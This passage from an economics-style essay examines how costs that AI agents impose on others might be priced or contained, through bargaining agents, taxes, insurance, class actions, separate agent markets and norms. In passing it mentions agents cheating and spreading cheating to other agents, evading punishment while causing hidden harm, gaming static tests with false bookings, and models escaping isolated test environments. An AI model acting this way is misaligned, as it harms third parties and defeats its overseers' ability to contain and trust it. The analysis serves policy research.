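Suppose joining costs nothing. The users need 273 members to cover the 3 that A's principal wants, because 273 × 0.011 is just over 3. If exactly 273 join, none of them wants to leave, since the deal would then fall through. This equilibrium is efficient, but there is another in which nobody joins, because one person can't pay for the deal alone.

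Even the efficient equilibrium is fragile. After paying, each of the 273 members gains only about 0.00001 a day. If joining costs a user 0.001, she does better by staying out whatever the others do, so nobody joins. In Dixit and Olson's model, too, the efficient outcome doesn't survive even very small transaction costs. They also outline a form of compulsion that restores efficiency. In the example, a binding vote that made every user pay 0.004 would leave each of them 0.007 better off.

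### Objections to the participation argument

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) discusses two objections to Dixit and Olson. One is that their example breaks Coase's conditions, because the benefit has no owner who can exclude people who don't pay. The other is that an efficient equilibrium exists, and it isn't clear why people would fail to coordinate on it.

They answer both with two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost, each gains 8. But suppose one family refuses to take part, waits until the other has bought a cable, and then pays for access. If they split the gains from access equally, the buyer gains 5 from a poor cable and only 4 from a good one, so it buys the poor one. The family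 that waited gains 10 instead of 8, so it prefers to wait, even though the owner can exclude it and nobody faces any transaction costs.

This depends on what a family can commit to. Ellingsen and Paltseva assume that people can refuse to hear any offers and, more debatably, that they can't then make an offer of their own. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, reaches a narrower result. With two parties, every equilibrium that meets their consistency condition is efficient, but with more than two and voluntary participation, all such equilibria can be inefficient. This fits the running example, where A and B can reach a good bargain for themselves but a thousand users probably can't.

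Compelling everyone to take part in the talks doesn't solve the problem if they can still say no. Suppose light use is worth either 0.002 or 0.02 a day to each user, with equal probability, and only that user knows which. The total gain is still about 11. A user who gains 0.02 will be tempted to claim 0.002, because her claim affects what she pays but hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead. If everyone does this, the users offer 2 in total and A's principal refuses. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves a general version of this result. If everybody must agree and each person's valuation is private, then under very mild conditions the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile change approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that the change is worthwhile overall.

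A's principal could make every user's decision count by promising light use if all 1,000 users pay and threatening the option that hurts them most if even one refuses. No user could then leave payment to the others. Segal shows that such offers can produce an efficient outcome in theory, but also why they tend to fail in large groups. If each acceptance has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, about 10 of the 1,000 will go missing, and the deal will almost certainly collapse whatever any one user chooses.

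People sometimes contribute when, in theory, they shouldn't. Wikipedia gets most of its funding from small donations by millions of readers, although most readers give nothing and can use it anyway. A single large user can also solve the problem for everyone. If a university lost 5 a day from A's rerouted traffic, it would pay A's principal 3 by itself, and the small users would benefit for free.

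Joining is also easier when the benefit goes only to those who join. The US National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003 and now holds more than 200 million phone numbers. Each unwanted sales call is a small nuisance, but registering takes a minute and protects only the registered number, so nobody can rely on someone else to do it. Dishonest callers ignore the registry. A registry like this wouldn't work for the ordinary database users, because if they all share the same servers, the service can't become faster for only one of them.

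### Pollution permits

One would expect a formal interface to fail to address air pollution, because it affects millions of people slightly and each of them can leave the problem to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats it as serious enough that governments pass laws to make people pollute less. Some of those laws use markets.

In 1990 the US Congress limited power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages lungs. The limit from 2010 was about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. Each permit allowed one ton, and plants could trade permits. If one plant could remove a ton for $100 and another for $400, the first could remove an extra ton and sell its permit to the second for $250. Both would gain $150, and total emissions would stay the same. Plants had to measure their emissions, and a plant without enough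 permits paid $2,000 for each excess ton. By 2007, emissions had already fallen below the 2010 limit, although cheaper low-sulphur coal also helped.

The two plants in a trade still ignore everyone downwind. This does little damage because the limit protects the public, and trading determines only which plant makes the cuts. Congress set the limit and monitors verified compliance, so the people who breathe the air didn't have to join anything or prove their losses.

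How well such a system works depends on its limit. The European Union issued too many carbon permits in the first years of its market, and by 2007 they were worth almost nothing. A limit on total tons also lets plants move pollution from empty countryside to the edge of a city, much as A moves its traffic from B to the ordinary users.

A similar limit could work for the shared database. The operator can count queries, and A sends many of them whether or not it reroutes them, so a low enough limit on the total would lead A to use the database lightly without any payment from the users. The kind of cheating Vaid studied would be much harder to limit this way, because an operator can count only the cheats it detects and cannot measure how many other agents each cheat will influence.

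## Ways to make outside harms count

Most outside harms are harder to limit than database queries, because they are harder to count and often nobody can refuse the activity that causes them. Researchers have proposed several ways to make agents and their principals take such harms into account.

### Personal agents that bargain for everyone affected

If people avoid making deals because it takes too much effort, software could make the deals for them. Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows its owner's preferences in detail. A delivery truck's agent plans a route and finds that the price for entering a certain street is high because a child there has asthma. The truck's owner pays the residents this "clean air fee" or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or below. The agents of 10,000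 people who live near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting more pollution.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents lower the transaction costs of finding partners, communicating with them and drawing up contracts. People like to finish negotiating because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by the cost of computing, so it can start negotiating 18 months before a summer rental and hold many negotiations at once. Easier communication also creates problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers get too many applications to read. Sellers may also respond to expert shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

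*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to writers and artists, who can't afford to negotiate individually with AI developers. Personal agents would negotiate licences for them under two layers of supervision. This is a relatively favourable case, because a creator with an enforceable copyright can withhold a work from a developer that doesn't pay. The database users have nothing to withhold, so even if bargaining were easy, each would gain by letting the others pay.

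Some people also hold out for more than they would lose. In response, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept for a new building, and software turns these figures into a single offer to the developer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier argues that exaggerating can't raise anyone's payment and only risks preventing the deal.

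The owner whose figure sets the price can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. If all three must agree and all get the same price, the developer has to pay $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. If the developer gains $240,000 from the project, the third owner can claim $80,000 instead of $60,000, and all three get $80,000. A developer who gains only $120,000 walks away even if all three owners are truthful, although their losses total $90,000. Paying each owner their own figure would be cheaper, but it would give all of them a reason to exaggerate.

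Krier would also charge people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. At 2 per cent a year, someone who demands $500,000 would pay $10,000 annually. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise a person with little money who really does value her home that much. His other safeguard would make a group that blocks a project compensate everyone who loses from the decision, such as people who will pay higher rents. Somebody would then have to measure losses spread across many people, which is the problem the bargaining was supposed to solve.

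Paying people for harm also gives them a reason to invent victims. Shahidi and colleagues discuss "Sybil attacks", in which one person creates many false identities, and systems that could prevent them by verifying that each account belongs to a different human. One such system scans people's irises. The residents near the factory might have to pass a similar check before they could be paid.

Bargaining also can't settle who holds the right in the first place. Krier accepts that this is a political choice and that starting wealth matters, since a poor farmer might sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash. He suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. A publicly funded agent would help the farmer negotiate, but he would still need the cash.

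Finally, people who aren't born yet can't say what they would accept, and people who don't know that something harms them won't tell their agents to object. Krier excludes catastrophic risks from bargaining. Someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't seeking an agreement, so the state has to forbid such acts and stop them.

### When workers' agents bargain with their employers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a case in which better bargaining agents don't help much. In the paper's model, firms replace workers with AI, and the laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector.

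Suppose a job costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the sector's products. Sales therefore fall by $35. If ten firms share this loss equally, the one that automates loses $3.50 and its rivals lose $31.50.

Each further job is harder to automate. If $s$ is the saving, $\ell$ the lost sales, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ a measure of how fast the difficulty rises, each firm automates a share $\alpha$ of its jobs, while a lower share would give all the firms the highest total profit:

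$$\alpha_{\text{each alone}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},\qquad \alpha_{\text{best together}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}.$$

With $k=100$, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs, although 35 per cent would be more profitable for all of them.

Workers' AI agents could demand severance pay, which narrows the gap by making automation more expensive and letting displaced workers keep spending. But most of the remaining harm falls on the owners of other firms, who aren't part of the negotiation. If five of the ten firms agree to restrain themselves, they still automate 52.5 per cent, because they ignore the other five firms' losses. Only an agreement among all ten lowers automation to 35 per cent.

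Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that even costless negotiation would fail, because each firm gains by automating more regardless of what it has promised. That is true of unenforced promises, but a binding contract with a large enough penalty would remove the gain from breaking them, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They argue more persuasively that firms couldn't enforce such a contract because they can't observe how much their rivals automate.

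### Taxes and caps

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the charge for each unit of an activity equal to the harm that unit does to others. Suppose A can send up to four batches of queries a day.

| Batch | Gain to A's principal | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 5 |
| Second | 6 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 5 |

Without a tax, A sends all four batches, and its total gain of 20 equals the harm. With a tax of 5 a batch, A sends two, for a gain of 14 and a harm of 10, so the net gain is 4. The tax doesn't reduce this net gain, because the government receives what A pays. If the government mistakenly sets the tax at 3, A sends three batches, and if it sets the tax at 7, A sends one. The net gain is 3 in both cases, so a moderate error still leaves people better off than no tax.

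The government can set this tax if it knows the harm per batch, but to set a cap it also needs some idea of what the queries are worth to A. Suppose each batch becomes worth 4 more to A's principal. Under the tax, A now sends all four batches, as it should, because each is worth more than the harm it does. The total is 16, whereas a cap of two batches would hold it to 12.

But if the fourth batch would crash the server and cost users 50, A would still send it under the same tax of 5, and the total would be −29. A cap is safer when harm rises suddenly past some point, and a tax is better when harm rises steadily but the value of the activity is uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman made this comparison in 1974.

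Shahidi and colleagues see Cloudflare's fee for crawlers as an application of Pigou's reasoning, because the crawler's owner pays for the burden on the website. But the website sets the price in its own interest. In the table, a site that bore all the harm could charge 6 and sell two batches, for a profit of 2, or charge 8 and sell one, for a profit of 3. It would charge 8, and one worthwhile batch would go unsent. If most of the harm fell on readers instead, the site might charge too little.

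A tax also has to apply to the right thing. If the government taxed only the queries that disturb B, A would reroute them and the ordinary users would be worse off.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the right tax on each automated job is $31.50, equal to the lost sales that fall on rivals. They point out that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that competitors would never see. The loss grows with the square of the excess automation, so a tax that halves the excess removes three quarters of the loss.

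However, the authority might tax automation when it should subsidize it. In the model, a subsidy is the right policy if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, because automation then increases sales. The basic model also assumes that firms' owners spend nothing on the sector's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that there is less excess automation when owners do spend there.

### A simulated tax on water

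*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) tested a tax in a simulation of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Nine households along the river decide each year how many fields to irrigate, up to ten. Water that one household takes doesn't reach the households downstream or the lake at the river's end, where the households fish.

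Each household's tax was a fixed rate multiplied by its own number of fields and by the total number that it and a neighbour irrigated. At a rate of 0.25, a household with four fields next to one with six would pay 0.25 × 4 × 10 = 10. The table shows households' wealth after 100 years.

| Tax rate | Poorest household | Richest household |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 |
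| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 |

Without the tax, every household except the three furthest upstream was in debt within ten years. With it, enough water reached the lower fields and the lake that even the poorest household ended up richer than the richest had been without it. Quadrupling the rate made little difference, so in this model the government could get the rate quite wrong and still do a lot of good.

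The simulation is weak evidence about how AI agents would respond to a tax. Experts wrote the payoff formulas and chose the rate, and a program calculated the farmers' best strategies. The wealth figures count income from farming and fishing, so they may not subtract the tax.

In other versions, language models played the farmers. When the researchers told them to be altruistic, the poorest household still ended up in debt with all three models tested. This suggests that payoffs influence behaviour more reliably than instructions to be altruistic. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those versions gave the models a much cruder choice, between high and low water use.

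Shi and colleagues also simulated a central authority that gave every household the same number of fields. The community survived, with more inequality than under the tax, but farming eventually collapsed because the authority predicted the river's flow badly. A cap based on a bad forecast could fail the same way.

### Payments that adjust while the agent learns

A government may not know in advance how an AI agent will respond to a tax or subsidy, especially if the agent is still learning. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes finding the right payment by trial and error. The party harmed by the agent's actions pays the agent to behave differently.

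Suppose A's principal gains 4 more from heavy use than from some gentler alternative, but the payer doesn't know this. The payer offers 6 and A switches. It then offers 3 and A switches back, then 4.5, then 3.75, and so on until it is close to 4. In general, the smallest payment that makes the agent choose action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\tau^*(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent expects to earn from then on if it takes that action. Once the payer has estimated these amounts, it learns which actions are worth paying for. Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible total then shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

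The proof assumes one payer and one agent, that the agent learns to do nearly as well as it could have given the payments, and that every state comes up often enough for the payer to experiment. A capable negotiator might keep refusing good offers in order to push up the price, which would break the second assumption.

Helou's simulation tested a simpler arrangement, in which an agent could take a fast, polluting route or a slower one that reduced pollution. A fixed subsidy for the cleaner route increased total welfare and cut pollution, but the simulation didn't test payments that adjust during the run. The method also requires the victims to pay, so the 1,000 users would first have to find someone to act for all of them.

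### Insurers

Insurance can make a company count harm that it couldn't afford to pay for. In the section on liability, a company with only $300,000 tested a risky agent on a network it hadn't isolated, although the agent would do $1 million of damage if it escaped.

Suppose the law now requires insurance for the full $1 million. An insurer that can inspect the network would charge about $100,000 a test without isolation and $40,000 with it. Isolation costs $20,000, so testing with isolation costs $60,000 in total. The company therefore isolates the network, or stops testing if a test is worth less than $60,000.

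If the insurer can't see whether the network is isolated, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company saves $20,000 by not isolating it. The insurer could make the company pay the first $300,000 of any loss, but this only restores the incentive the company had without insurance, which was too weak. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on inspection. Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but a single flaw in a popular AI model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

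An insurer can also act for the victims. Krier imagines a health insurer whose agent offers people lower premiums if they let their own agents discourage them from buying sugary food, because the insurer would otherwise pay for some of the consequences. If 5,000 small shops each lose $20 a year to badly behaved agents, none will do much about it. An insurer that covers all of them loses $100,000 a year, enough to justify negotiating with the agents' operators or suing them. But insurance policies usually leave small losses to the customer, so the insurer would never pay for a harm of a cent a day.

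### Class claims and public bodies

A class action lets a few people sue for everyone who suffered a similar harm. In most American class actions for money, victims are included automatically unless they opt out, which removes the main difficulty with voluntary coalitions. Companies' terms of service may ban class actions, but such bans don't bind people who never agreed to the terms.

The system works best when each loss is fairly large. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had revealed people's search terms to websites, which came to less than 7 cents for each of about 129 million class members. The money left after lawyers' fees was to go to universities and non-profit groups instead. In 2019 the US Supreme Court sent the case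 back because it wasn't clear that anyone had suffered an injury that allowed them to sue.

A settlement that pays victims nothing can still deter the company. The bigger worry is that lawyers have an incentive to accept a low settlement quickly if it includes a good fee for them, and a class member with 7 cents at stake has no reason to check their work.

Public bodies can sue over harms that private lawyers would ignore. In 1998, 46 American states settled with the big tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. The states spent only a small share of the money on preventing smoking, so the people harmed had little control over how their representatives used it.

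A public body can also bargain. In 1997 New York City agreed to pay for land protection and cleaner farming in the hills that supply its water, which spared it from building a filtration plant that would have cost billions of dollars. About nine million people benefit, and customers pay through their water bills, so nobody could leave others to pay their share. The database users can't make this kind of bargain for themselves. New York could because it had the power to charge everyone, knew where the water came from and would otherwise have had to pay for the plant itself.

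### Keeping agent markets partly separate

The remedies so far require someone to quantify the harm. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers limiting how far problems among agents can spread, whatever form they take. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The sandbox's "permeability" is how much events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

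One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two people's agents both want the same hotel room. The agent that gives way receives some of this currency and can later spend it on something its user cares about more. If the currency collapsed, some people would get worse holidays, but their bank balances would be safe. Regulators could also supervise exchanges between this currency and ordinary money, so that a crash among agents didn't immediately spread to the wider economy.

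Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in American share prices. Prices mostly recovered within the hour. Regulators later introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. These pauses act as temporary barriers, but they can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015 they took effect more than 1,200 times and made some investment funds harder to price.

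Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox with no connection to the rest of the economy would be useless, because agents are valuable for what they do for people outside it. Every company also gains by connecting its own agents to more customers and services, while the risk falls on everyone. Keeping the markets apart is therefore a social dilemma too, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate effort a highly permeable agent economy will emerge.

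A separate currency would not help the database users, because A's queries would slow the server whatever currency A used. Barriers against physical effects have to limit what agents can reach, and they can fail, as happened when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment. Barriers seem most useful for testing new kinds of agents and for containing financial losses that could spread quickly.

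### Norms that agents can learn

People often behave well towards strangers because others would otherwise disapprove or refuse to deal with them, even when no court would get involved. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, want AI agents to take part in this kind of informal enforcement.

Suppose A's agent trades with 20 other agents, and each relationship is worth 0.5 a day to each side. A's principal gains 3 a day by rerouting instead of using the database lightly. If seven trading partners refuse to deal with anyone who overloads free services, A's principal loses 3.5 a day by rerouting, so light use is better for it. The users needn't organise, and nobody has to calculate their losses. A norm such as "don't overload free services" can also cover methods that no contract mentions.

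Each partner loses 0.5 a day by refusing to trade, so each would rather leave the refusing to others. Hadfield and colleagues say it is still an open question why people accept such losses. One possibility is that people also punish those who fail to punish. Another is that people punish to show they still support the shared rules, because they would be worse off if the rules collapsed.

The partners must also agree on what deserves punishment. The essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which democratically chosen panels or juries would write standards, publish examples and answer agents' questions as they arise. For instance, a retailers' association could set one up to tell its members' agents how to respond when a politician asks them to drop a supplier.

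The essay distinguishes competence from compliance. An agent is normatively competent if it does nearly as well as an agent that already knows all the local norms and how people enforce them. It is compliant if it rarely commits punishable acts, even when nobody would catch it. A skilled fraudster is competent but not compliant, so an agent that only learns to avoid punishment could still do a lot of hidden harm.

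All this is a research agenda, without experiments. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) suggest how to begin testing such agents. They imagine rival booking systems that reserve tables that may go unused, to be sure of seats for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and some tables end up empty while some people can't get in. In a test where the restaurants behave as they did last year, the false bookings would look like a success. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want tests in which the other parties adapt to what the agent does.

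Norms can also be bad. The theory behind the essay explains how a group enforces any shared set of rules, including unfair ones. For example, sellers' agents could enforce a cartel without any agreement by refusing to deal with a shop that cuts its prices. Hadfield and colleagues note that stable enforcement needs clear, general and neutral rules. This excludes some arbitrary rules, but a clear and general rule can still be harmful.

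Their own examples show how hard some judgments would be. In one, an agent must decide whether to drop a supplier whose salesperson insults a political party. Some communities would say that civility matters in business, others that the opinion is irrelevant. If thousands of agents consult the same institution, an innocent supplier could lose nearly all its customers in an afternoon because of one wrong answer.

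Trivedi and colleagues argue that affected people need to be able to present their own information, challenge the outcome and demand reasons. They also warn that a group can settle into a bad pattern that is hard to leave, as when pricing programs all keep prices high. Informal norms offer no way to appeal, so the supplier may not learn why its orders stopped. A formal institution could hear the appeal, but like any court, it would need staff, procedures and some protection from political pressure.

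### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What someone must measure | Who must act | What happens when it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bargaining agents | What each affected person would accept | Nearly everyone affected, and a court to enforce deals | Worthwhile deals fail, or poor people sell their rights cheaply |
| Taxes and caps | Harm per unit for a tax, a safe total for a cap | A government that can demand records | Too much or too little of the activity until someone changes the figure |
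| Insurance and representation | Risks and precautions, or the victims' combined loss | Insurers, lawyers or officials | Careless companies pay no more than careful ones, or representatives settle for too little |
| Separate agent markets | What crosses the boundary | Regulators and most operators together | The barrier blocks useful trade or lets harm through |
| Learned norms | Whether conduct belongs to a disapproved kind | Many agents willing to refuse deals | Innocent parties lose their partners, or a bad norm persists |

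A wrong tax rate is much easier to notice than a bargain that failed because one person exaggerated. The tax produces figures every year, so officials can see whether the activity has fallen and change the rate, but the failed bargain leaves no evidence that anything worthwhile was lost.

Different proposals also suit different harms. A tax would do little about cheating that spreads from agent to agent, as in Vaid's experiments, and the eventual victims couldn't bargain over software they hadn't bought yet. Separating the agents or relying on norms seems more promising there.
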